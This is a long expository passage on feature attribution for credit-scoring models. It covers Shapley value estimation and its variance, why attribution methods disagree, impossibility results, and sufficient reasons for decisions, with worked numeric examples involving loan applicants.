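Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, notes that the variance of Kernel SHAP's estimates falls to zero once the method has evaluated every set, provided that the way of computing v is fixed. The German Credit runs cover only 1.6% of the sets. We also can't tell from these runs how much of the variation comes from sampling sets rather than background records, because the seed that Hwang and colleagues changed between runs does not control which sets Kernel SHAP draws.

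Better estimators get more from the same number of evaluations. Many of them use paired sampling, which evaluates each set together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. Any value function splits into two parts:

- an even part, [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2, which is the same for a set S and its complement Sᶜ;
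- an odd part, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2, which changes sign between them.

The even part of the value function, which is the same for a set of features and its complement, contributes nothing to the Shapley values. Adding a feature to a set changes the even part by some amount, and adding it to the set of remaining features changes it by the opposite amount. The two changes have the same weight, so they cancel. Paired sampling separates the even part from the odd part, so an estimator can ignore the even part.

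In the earlier model with missed payments and low savings, the Shapley values depend on only two differences in v. The difference between having both features and having neither is 0.94 − 0.25 = 0.69, and the difference between missed payments alone and low savings alone is 0.61 − 0.46 = 0.15. The Shapley values are therefore (0.69 + 0.15)/2 = 0.42 for missed payments and (0.69 − 0.15)/2 = 0.27 for low savings, the same as before.

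Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find the most important interactions between features and then fits only the odd part. In tests on eight problems, with about 100 evaluations per feature, it had the lowest average error on the four largest, which have 60 to 101 features, but other methods did better on each of the four smaller ones. On one 60-feature problem, its mean squared error was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ for LeverageSHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP. In the illustration with scores of 0.050 and 0.045, this sixteenfold reduction would cut reversals from 36% to 8%. *PolySHAP* (2026) also reports more accurate estimates than Kernel SHAP by including interactions between features, and its estimates converge to the exact values as the number of evaluations approaches the full number of sets.

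Most estimators use sets that are fixed in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a statistical model to the evaluations made so far and uses it to choose the next pair of sets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier method also did this, but its calculations could take hours or days. ShapleyOG cuts that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. For the same total computing time, it was on average more accurate than the best non-adaptive methods when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. Small credit models may run too quickly to benefit. For tree-based models, exact algorithms such as TreeSHAP make sampling sets unnecessary.

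These estimators all treat v as fixed, so they do not remove the variation from drawing different background records for each run. A lender could use the best of them and still give Alice different reasons on different days.

A lender can also check whether a ranking is settled before reporting it. Goldwasser and Hooker's test calculates how unlikely the leading feature's advantage would be if another feature's true score were at least as high. If a run estimated the two scores in the illustration exactly right, at 0.050 and 0.045, the test would give a p-value of 0.72. With sixteen times the sample, the p-value would still be 0.16, and reaching the usual 0.05 would take about 31 times the original sample. Testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false positives, so they also provide a version for repeated checks.

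Agreement among five reruns is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it looks. If two features were equally likely to rank higher in each run, the same one would still rank higher in all five runs one time in sixteen.

The extra computation may be practical for an individual applicant. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once, which is under ten seconds each. Sixteen times the work would take more than two weeks for all 9,000, but less than three minutes for one person who contests a refusal.

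If the disagreement disappears with more sampling, it supports only the weakest of the three conclusions, that a single run is unreliable. Even a stable ranking can mislead. A lender who establishes that one feature's attribution is 0.050 and another's is 0.045 has correctly identified the top feature, but it would be odd to give the applicant that feature as the main reason and leave out the other.

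More sampling does not resolve the disagreement between log-odds and probability, or between a gradient and an average over a path. These disagreements are better evidence for the stronger conclusion, that attributions as a class miss the reasons, but they establish it only if there are no good grounds for choosing one quantity over another. Kumar and Chandran think there often are. They recommend explaining the output that the lender actually uses, which for an accept-or-reject decision would be the decision itself rather than log-odds or probability. The plain gradient is also a poor choice for someone who wants to know what raised her risk to 0.99, since it measures only how the output would change if her record changed slightly.

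These mechanisms give little support to the strongest conclusion, that there are no reasons to find. In each invented model, we know exactly how the output depends on the features, and the open question is how to summarise that dependence in one score per feature. The model that gives everyone 0.067 comes closest to having no reasons, because no feature affects its output. Exact Shapley values correctly give every feature in that model a score of zero.

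## When two attribution methods disagree, is one of them right?

Two attribution methods can rank the same applicant's features differently and both be correct, because they often measure different things. Showing that a method is wrong requires deciding what it was supposed to measure and then checking its results against something other than another method's attributions.

### How much methods disagree

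Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered methods to disagree if the top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. All but one thought the scores could not be compared directly between methods.

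The researchers built six measures from these answers. Four compare two methods' lists of top features. Feature agreement is the share of features that appear on both lists. Rank agreement also requires the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. If one method lists savings, age and duration while another lists age, savings and duration, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is one-third. The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the methods order a chosen set of features.

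Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on six kinds of model and four datasets. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The datasets were COMPAS (criminal defendants, with seven features), German Credit (with twenty features in their version), a set of news articles and a set of photographs.

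For a neural network trained on COMPAS, at least 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether a feature was a region of the picture or a single pixel. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

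Feature agreement on COMPAS was somewhat higher than the stricter measures, but this is partly an artefact of comparing the top five of only seven features. Two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average.

Sampling noise cannot explain much of the disagreement. Kernel SHAP evaluated all 128 subsets of the seven features. For the other methods that sample, the researchers increased the sample size until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. But their figures are averages over all test cases, so they do not show how often the methods disagree about near-certain predictions.

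In a separate study, another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, looked at pairs of COMPAS explanations from different methods and said which they would rely on. In 33% of cases they preferred a method for its theory or because it was more recent, in 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Intuition is a poor guide to which method is right. If a model relies heavily on a defendant's race, a faithful explanation may look wrong to someone who expects the model to rely on prior convictions.

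Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's introduction reports that 86% of participants used rules of thumb or were unsure, but this figure covers only these fourteen people.

### Sensitivity, contribution and the reference point

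On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. A linear model shows why this might happen.

Suppose a model sets the probability that an applicant is a bad risk at 0.10, plus 0.01 for each month of the loan and 0.05 for each missed payment. An applicant with a 72-month loan and two missed payments gets 0.92. The average applicant has a 24-month loan and one missed payment, and gets 0.39.

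| Quantity | Loan length | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with loan length in months | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gradient, with loan length in years | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| SHAP, compared with the average applicant | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| SHAP, compared with someone who has the same loan and no missed payments | 0 | 0.10 |

Every number in the table is correct. The gradient is a rate per unit, so its ranking of the features changes if the lender records the loan term in years. In a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients both multiply that rate by the applicant's distance from the reference, and gradient times input is the special case in which the reference is zero. Methods that multiply by a distance can therefore agree with each other but disagree with methods that report only the rate.

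Units also matter in more complex models. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, a 2024 simulation study, examines how common ways of scaling and encoding features affect the quality of explanations.

The last two rows of the table differ only in the reference. This applicant is riskier than the average applicant mainly because her loan is so long. When she is compared with someone who wants the same loan and has never missed a payment, she is riskier entirely because of her missed payments. Sarpong and Commey report an experiment by Sturmfels and colleagues in which integrated gradients gave most features of one input opposite signs depending on whether the reference was zero or the average. They argue that this is a fault only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present the result as the one correct attribution. That seems right,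 but an applicant who receives a list of three reasons usually isn't told about the reference.

### A feature that the model never uses

Marginal and conditional Shapley values can disagree even for the same model, applicant and background data, because the conditional method fills in missing features using only people who match the applicant on the known ones.

Another invented model gives anyone with missed payments a 0.90 probability of being a bad risk and everyone else 0.10. The records also show whether people have an overdraft, but the model does not use this information. Of ten background applicants, four have both missed payments and an overdraft, four have neither, one has only missed payments and one has only an overdraft. The applicant whose prediction is being explained has both.

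| Features known | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| missed payments | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| overdraft | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Four of the five people with overdrafts have missed payments, so the model's average output for them is (4 × 0.90 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.74. The marginal calculation doesn't account for the link between overdrafts and missed payments, so its value for the overdraft alone stays at 0.50.

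The marginal Shapley values are 0.40 for missed payments and 0 for the overdraft. The conditional values are (0.40 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.28 and (0.24 + 0) / 2 = 0.12. Both pairs add up to 0.40, the prediction minus the base value. If overdrafts and missed payments always went together, the conditional method would give each of them 0.20, although the model would still use only missed payments.

The zero correctly measures the overdraft's effect on the output, because changing that entry in the record would not change the output. The 0.12 is also correct, but it measures what someone can infer about the output from the overdraft, since a person who knew only about the overdraft could predict a higher score.

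Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave those seven non-zero scores. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. But an auditor who suspects that a permitted feature is a proxy for a forbidden one might want to know that the forbidden one predicts the output.

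*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither definition is right in general and that the choice between them depends on the application. According to Sarpong and Commey, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats the choice as a question about causes. They also paraphrase a theorem from that paper: when features are perfectly correlated, the scores they get under the two definitions can differ by any factor.

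Marginal values better answer Alice's question of why the model classed her as a high risk, because a feature that the model does not use cannot be a reason for its decision. But not every marginal ranking is a ranking of reasons, and the method has a serious weakness, which is that it runs the model on combinations of features that no real person has.

Attribution methods can create records with impossible combinations of features, such as the teenage grandmothers in *Rational Shapley Values* (2021). Its author thinks such records may not matter much if the aim is to map the model's decision boundary, but prefers conditional Shapley values for explaining the model and data together, where impossible combinations could cause trouble. Artificial records can also help hide discrimination. Slack and colleagues, whose attack Sarpong and Commey describe, trained models that discriminated on real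 records but not on the artificial ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP create, so the explanations looked harmless.

Conditional values avoid artificial records but are hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, any one of them identifies her record. Whichever feature comes first then gets the entire difference between her prediction and the average, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result. One can treat nearby values as matches, but the scores then depend on how close the values must be.

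### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey propose a general rule. A disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods use the same value function, reference, path and distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise, they hold, it reflects those choices. Before reporting a disagreement, they would have researchers do three things:

- check that both methods explain the same output and treat the same things as features;
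- compare their value functions and references;
- measure each method's approximation error against a run with more computation.

Most of the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues measured would fail the second check. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) likewise say that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions and that we should expect them to differ even if both are faithful.

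The rule is useful but slightly too strong, because disagreement between exact calculations can be informative if one knows what each calculation measures. In the overdraft example, the gap between 0 and 0.12 comes from using different value functions, but anyone who knows both definitions can infer from the gap that the overdraft predicts the output without affecting it.

Under the rule, disagreement between methods also gives much less support to the argument from conflict. If a gradient method attributes a decision to missed payments and a SHAP run attributes it to the length of the loan, the results conflict only if both are meant to identify the same thing.

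### What a score can reveal about changes

Many people read a feature's score as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. The paper's main theorem shows that such inferences can be worthless.

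It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means the scores add up to the prediction minus the base value. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Consider one applicant, one feature and a range of values around hers. Somebody wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows in that range, such as whether risk rises or falls with debt, and has only the attribution to go on. Any rule for deciding between the two satisfies

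specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule correctly keeps that hypothesis, taken over all models with one behaviour. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the rule correctly rejects it, taken over all models with the other behaviour. Even tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the range, and some of the reference data must lie outside it. Second, the class of possible models must include every model that shows either behaviour within the range and is made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

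An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the reference is a person with no debt, and two models both assign a risk of 0.25 to that person and 0.94 to an applicant with a debt of 5,000. Completeness requires the score for debt to be 0.69 in both models. But in the first model the risk rises from 0.92 at a debt of 4,000 to 0.96 at 6,000, while in the second it falls from 0.96 to 0.92 over the same range. Paying off 1,000 would therefore lower the applicant's risk under the first model and raise it under the second, even though debt has the same score in both.

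The theorem doesn't concern disagreement among methods, although Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that such disagreement is mathematically unavoidable. Two complete and linear methods could give identical scores for every applicant and still be useless for telling an applicant whether to reduce her debt. The theorem also doesn't show that a Shapley value measures its own estimand incorrectly. The 0.69 correctly measures the difference between the applicant and the reference.

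The theorem does not cover classes of simple models, such as linear ones, for which most attribution methods correctly recover the model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can always distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the change is small enough. Another option is to run the model on altered records. If a model's output cannot change faster than its inputs, their formula implies that about five evaluations would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in one feature, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Ten features that vary together would require roughly 20,000 evaluations.

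The theorem also describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for a lender's model than for the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied the average case for a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the reference data, a complete and linear attribution had the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

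They also tested real networks. For each of five tabular and three image datasets, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. They moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether raising or lowering it gave the higher average output. This gave them a correct answer that did not depend on any attribution method. In a second task, they checked whether they could tell from a feature's score how strongly the output responded to that feature.

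SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on many, and on images every method was close to chance. If the reasons for Alice's refusal are the things she could change to get a better result, these experiments are stronger evidence that SHAP scores miss those reasons than any number of unstable reruns would be. They are not evidence against SHAP as an account of how she differs from the average applicant.

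*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features, and it proves a positive result for such scores.

### Tests with a known answer

Another way to check an attribution method is to test whether it finds a shortcut the model is known to use. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The experimenters insert words that give away the correct class, verify that the trained model relies on them, and then see whether the method ranks them near the top. The verification is essential because the model may not use the inserted words, even though they predict the class.

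A method that misses a planted word has failed an important test. Finding the word is less conclusive, because a word that decides the class by itself should be easier to find than the leading feature when several are nearly tied, as they are for applicant 187.

Testing attribution methods on a model when we know which features it uses also does not settle what the scores should be. The overdraft model is in effect such a test, because we know it uses only missed payments. Marginal Shapley values pass by giving the overdraft zero, and conditional values fail by giving it 0.12, although they correctly measure what they are defined to measure. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds that, even for a trivial model, the Shapley value and a smallest set of features sufficient for the prediction are two equally valid standards for a correct explanation.

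When nobody knows which features the model relied on, experimenters often delete the top-ranked features and see how far the prediction falls. But deletion can produce an unnatural input, and the prediction may fall for that reason instead. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model without those features and measuring the loss of accuracy. This avoids the problem, but it tests a new model. In the overdraft example, a model retrained without missed payments could use the overdraft instead, and its accuracy might fall only slightly. Missed payments would then look less important than they were to the original model.

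Adebayo and colleagues introduced two randomisation tests in 2018. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, and in the other, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases. According to Sarpong and Commey, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient calculation to make pictures cleaner, failed both, and produced much the same picture even for a network that had learned nothing.

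These tests can rule out a method but cannot show that one is right, because a method could respond to every change in the weights and still rank the features wrongly. The results may also not generalize. In later work, Sarpong and Commey treat them as findings about a particular implementation, network and dataset, and their summary lists no results for Kernel SHAP, TreeSHAP or LIME. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly with one another, so the best method by one measure is often the worst by another.

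### A stable explanation can be unfaithful

The randomisation tests show why stability is not enough. A program could tell every applicant that her savings, age and loan length were the main reasons, without consulting the model. Its list would never vary between reruns, but it would also stay the same if someone replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure that separates the two properties. If φ is the list of scores and I is a change to the input x, infidelity is

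E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where the average runs over the changes one wants to test. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs.

In the linear model, each month of loan length has a true effect of 0.01 and each missed payment has a true effect of 0.05. Suppose a program swaps these two numbers in everyone's explanation, and the infidelity test removes either one month or one missed payment, with equal probability. The program is perfectly stable but has an infidelity of 0.0016, whereas the gradient is just as stable and has an infidelity of zero.

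The exact SHAP scores of 0.48 and 0.05 have an infidelity of about 0.11, which is much worse than that of the program's wrong numbers. The test treats each score as an effect per unit, but 0.48 is the total effect of 48 extra months. Dividing each SHAP score by the applicant's distance from the average on that feature gives 0.01 and 0.05, and the infidelity falls to zero. A faithfulness test therefore has to match the quantity the method computes, or it will penalise correct scores.

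Yeh and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it more stable without increasing its infidelity. But stability achieved in other ways can be misleading. The K-means backgrounds, for example, gave repeatable scores that were further from the full-data result.

Instability can be a sign of faithfulness when the input changes. Bove and colleagues point out that a model may behave very differently for two similar people, in which case faithful explanations of its predictions should differ too. This argument does not apply to variation between reruns, where neither the record nor the model changes.

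## Can one decision have several sufficient reasons?

A lender's model gives a 0.95 probability of being a bad risk to anyone with low savings or a bad credit history, and 0.05 to everyone else. The lender turns down everyone above 0.5. One applicant has both low savings and a bad credit history. Either alone would have been enough to turn her down, since changing just one of them would have left her probability at 0.95.

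A second lender's model gives 0.95 only to people with both marks. The same applicant also gets 0.95 from this model, but removing either mark would have got her the loan. With a reference person who has neither mark, the value functions are as follows.

| Features known | v if either mark is enough | v if it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| low savings | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| bad credit history | 0.95 | 0.05 |
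| both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first model, low savings add 0.90 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 0.45. In the second model, they add nothing if they come first and 0.90 if they come second, which also averages to 0.45. Credit history also gets 0.45 in both models. The applicant therefore receives the same list from both lenders. Because the list has only one number per feature, it doesn't show how the features combine, and she cannot tell whether she has one problem to fix or two.

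Other background data would change the totals. With one background person for each of the four combinations of marks, each feature scores 0.11 in the first model and 0.34 in the second, so the two features still tie within each model. Removing one feature at a time does distinguish the models, since each removal lowers the second model's output by 0.90 and leaves the first model's output unchanged. But this test gives both of the first model's features a score of zero, as if neither had mattered.

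The tie matters in practice when a lender reports only the main reason for a refusal. If the model has so many features that attributions must be estimated by sampling, noise alone determines which of two tied features ranks first in each run. Whichever feature is reported was enough for the refusal, and the report is misleading only because it implies that the other feature mattered less.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with an invented model that rates the taste of a beer from a written review. The model returns 0.6 for "Tastes good, refreshing", and "good" and "refreshing" each have a Shapley value of 0.1. Either word would have produced the 0.6 without the other, but a reader could equally suppose from the Shapley values that the model needed both.

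### Sufficient reasons and the complete reason

In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) treat a classifier as a function with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. The complete reason is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or".

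| | Either mark is enough | It takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| Sufficient reasons | low savings; bad credit history | low savings with bad credit history |
| Complete reason | low savings or bad credit history | low savings and bad credit history |
| Smallest changes that reverse the refusal | fixing both | fixing either one |

The last row follows from the complete reason. Darwiche and Ji (2022) show this for the general case in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*.

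For the first lender, one explanation could name the applicant's savings and another her credit history. Both would be true, even though they have no feature in common, because low savings and a bad credit history each guarantee a refusal. But the complete reason, which lists every set of facts that guarantees the decision, is unique. The model and the record determine that list without any background data or sampling, so two correct statements of the complete reason can differ only in how they are written.

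This weakens the argument from conflict. Its first premise, that two explanations cannot conflict if both identify the reasons for a decision, holds for complete reasons, but two lists with nothing in common may each give part of one complete reason. The example also counts against the strongest conclusion, that there are no reasons to find, because the first lender's model has a definite complete reason even if its reported main reason changes from run to run. Alice's two lists may not be like this, though, because the top three features from SHAP need not be sufficient for her refusal. To test whether they are, someone would have to hold those three features fixed and check whether any values of the other thirteen reverse it.

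Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. Under this rule, the first lender cannot say that it refused the applicant because of her savings, but it can say that it would have refused her even if her savings had been high, because of her credit history. The rule is stricter than ordinary speech, but it would stop a lender from presenting one of two sufficient reasons as the only one.

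Omitting a sufficient reason can also hide discrimination. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants with good grades who also passed an entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town, so there are two sufficient reasons for her admission. The first is her grades and exam result, and the second is her grades and hometown. Her admission is unbiased, because her grades and exam result would have got her in whatever her sex or hometown. But the second reason proves that the classifier treats some other applicants differently according to their hometown, and an auditor who saw only the first would miss this.

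Bob, another applicant, has good grades and comes from a rich town but failed the exam. Changing only his sex or only his hometown would not affect his admission, but changing both would get him rejected. An auditor who tested one protected feature at a time would therefore find nothing wrong. His admission is biased by Darwiche and Hirth's criterion, which is that every sufficient reason for the decision includes a protected feature.

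### How many sufficient reasons can there be?

A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, where each result determines the next test. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove that a case can have exponentially many sufficient reasons even if the tree applies only a few tests to it.

A hypothetical decision tree shows how one decision can have many sufficient reasons. Suppose every question concerns a different feature, and both branches below the first question would lead to a refusal for this applicant. Facts that guarantee a refusal on her own branch are not enough, because another answer to the first question would have sent her down the other branch. A sufficient reason must also include either her answer to the first question or facts that guarantee a refusal on the other branch. If each branch has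 n sufficient reasons, the whole tree therefore has n + n². A tree with a single question has one sufficient reason. If both branches lead to a refusal at every question above the bottom level, trees of two to six levels have 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The six-level tree contains 63 questions, but each applicant answers only six.

Trees trained on real data can have even more. On a dataset of loans, Audemard and colleagues found a median of about 459 trillion sufficient reasons per applicant. Many of these may differ only trivially, because the count treats every condition in a tree, such as income above a certain amount, as a separate feature. The loan trees grew without a depth limit and used 1,131 conditions on average. The median applicant had three sufficient reasons of the smallest possible size, which typically contained 16 conditions. On COMPAS, where the trees used far fewer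 conditions, the median number of sufficient reasons was 16.

A refusal by one of the loan trees has a unique complete reason, but written as a list it would be too long for anyone to read. Darwiche and Hirth represent it as a logical circuit instead. If the classifier is already in a suitable form, their method computes the circuit in time proportional to the classifier's size, however many sufficient reasons there are. Software can then use the circuit to answer questions such as whether the decision was biased.

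A simpler approach is to find one sufficient reason. A standard method starts with all the features, goes through them in turn, and drops each one if the remaining features still guarantee the decision. The result depends on the order. With the first lender's model, a program that checks savings first will drop them and report the credit history, while one that checks the credit history first will report savings. If the order varies, sufficient reasons can be as unstable as SHAP scores, even though every answer is correct. Fixing the order would make the answer repeatable, but the program would still report only one of the sufficient reasons.

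Finding sufficient reasons is much harder for neural networks. Finding the smallest sufficient set can require exponentially many checks as the number of features grows, and each check is itself a hard computational problem, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives a fast method for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. The method's guarantee is weaker than Darwiche and Hirth's because it covers only changes within a chosen distance of the applicant's actual values.

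*ReasonX* (2026) points out that sufficient reasons are undefined when a record is incomplete, because different ways of filling in the missing values may lead to different decisions.

### Do confident predictions have redundant support?

Researchers who experiment on larger models usually apply a looser test of sufficiency, hiding some features and checking whether the model still gives a high probability. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) replace each hidden feature with its average value. Their program hides features one by one, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least, to find a small set that keeps the output above a threshold. It then hides that set and repeats the search among the remaining features until they can no longer keep the output above the threshold.

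Carter and colleagues prove that this procedure distinguishes "or" from "and" in simple cases. If a model's output is the largest of several signals from separate groups of features, and each signal is enough by itself, the procedure returns each group separately. If the output is the smallest of the signals, it returns one set containing all the groups. On a real beer review, the procedure found three separate groups of words, each sufficient for a neural network to predict a good rating for aroma.

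The sets cannot overlap, so the program can miss some of them. Camburu and colleagues note that in "Tastes good, refreshing" both sufficient sets need the word "Tastes", so once the program has put it in one set, it cannot find the other. The program also returns nothing when the average input already gets the same decision. That could happen with many near-certain predictions on Give Me Some Credit, where most borrowers are good risks and the average one very likely is too.

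Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the same idea to photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and took pictures that a network classified with at least 99% confidence. On average, less than 5% of the pixels were enough to keep the confidence at 99%. One network was 95.2% accurate on whole images and 94.8% accurate when it was given only a selected 5% of each image's pixels. Four people classified such fragments correctly about 19% of the time and whole images roughly 94% of the time.

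Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model makes a confident decision from parts of the input that mean nothing to people. In a photograph of a pizza from ImageNet, a larger collection, the sufficient pixels showed mainly the outline of the plate and the table. New networks trained only on 5% fragments did almost as well on other fragments as networks trained and tested on whole images, so the fragments were not simply a quirk of overconfident networks. An explanation may therefore be faithful to the model even if it looks like nonsense to people.

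These experiments measured how small a sufficient set can be, not how many sufficient sets an image has. If 5% of an image is sufficient, the remaining 95% may or may not contain another sufficient set. There is some evidence that an image can have several, because two search procedures found sufficient pixels in different parts of the CIFAR-10 images, and all of the sets passed the test. Someone who treated the two results as rival explanations would have seen a disagreement, even though neither was wrong.

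In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches. They then searched for and counted the smallest groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence with the rest of the photograph blurred or blacked out. For about 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough.

When groups could not overlap, their widest search found only one such group for 79% of the photographs and two to four for about 18%. When two groups could share one patch, at least 31% of the photographs had more than one group. The paper also reports an average of 1.87 non-overlapping groups per photograph, but its percentages for non-overlapping groups imply an average of about 1.2. The percentages support the claim that a sizeable minority of images have several sufficient explanations. The search covers only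 some of the possible groups, so the true share could be higher.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) summarizes a test in which people predicted how an image classifier would respond to partly hidden images that had multiple explanations. Diagrams of several sufficient regions raised their average accuracy from 57% to 86%. Ordinary heatmaps, which show one score per region, were no better than no explanation.

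Later researchers have kept the 90% rule. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies it to irregular image regions and again collects several explanations per image. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) removes patches from a sufficient region and counts the smaller groups that still keep the network fairly confident. If the network needs all the patches together, its confidence should collapse as soon as a few are removed.

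None of this shows that redundancy increases with confidence. Shitole and colleagues report how many explanations images have, but don't compare confident predictions with unconfident ones. The overinterpretation paper gives some reason to doubt the link. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them. With a fixed threshold, one would expect less confident predictions to need more pixels, because hiding pixels should push them below the threshold sooner.

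A link between high probability and several sufficient reasons is still plausible for some models. Suppose a model refuses anyone with at least three of six marks and becomes more confident with each further mark. Any three marks are a sufficient reason, so an applicant with three marks has one sufficient reason, one with four has 4, one with five has 10, and one with all six has 20. The model is most certain about the applicant with all six. If that applicant's marks have equal Shapley values, the top three depend only on noise, and the top-three lists from two runs will have no feature in common one time in twenty. Both lists would then be sufficient reasons. But the second lender's model gives a probability of 0.95 and has only one sufficient reason, so a high probability does not guarantee several.

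### Can Shapley values rank irrelevant features first?

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature as more important than a relevant one, for yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

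Suppose a lender refuses everyone without a guarantor, and also everyone who combines low savings, a bad credit history and a long loan. It refuses an applicant who has a guarantor but also has all three risk factors. The three risk factors together are the only sufficient reason for the refusal, and the guarantor is irrelevant. But if the background data contain every combination of the four features equally often, the guarantor's Shapley value is −0.27 and each risk factor's is 0.23. Ranking the features by absolute value therefore puts the guarantor first in the explanation of her refusal, even though it counted in her favour.

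Reporting only positive scores would solve the problem here but not always. Suppose another lender refuses anyone with all of nine marks, and anyone with an overdraft and no guarantor. An applicant with all nine marks, an overdraft and a guarantor has one sufficient reason for refusal, the nine marks. With the same kind of background data, her overdraft scores 0.116, although it is not part of that reason, and each mark scores only 0.102.

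*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the sets of features over which Shapley values average. Any group of players might form in a game, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count in an explanation. The guarantor makes no difference once all three marks are known, so its −0.27 comes entirely from sets in which at least one mark is unknown.

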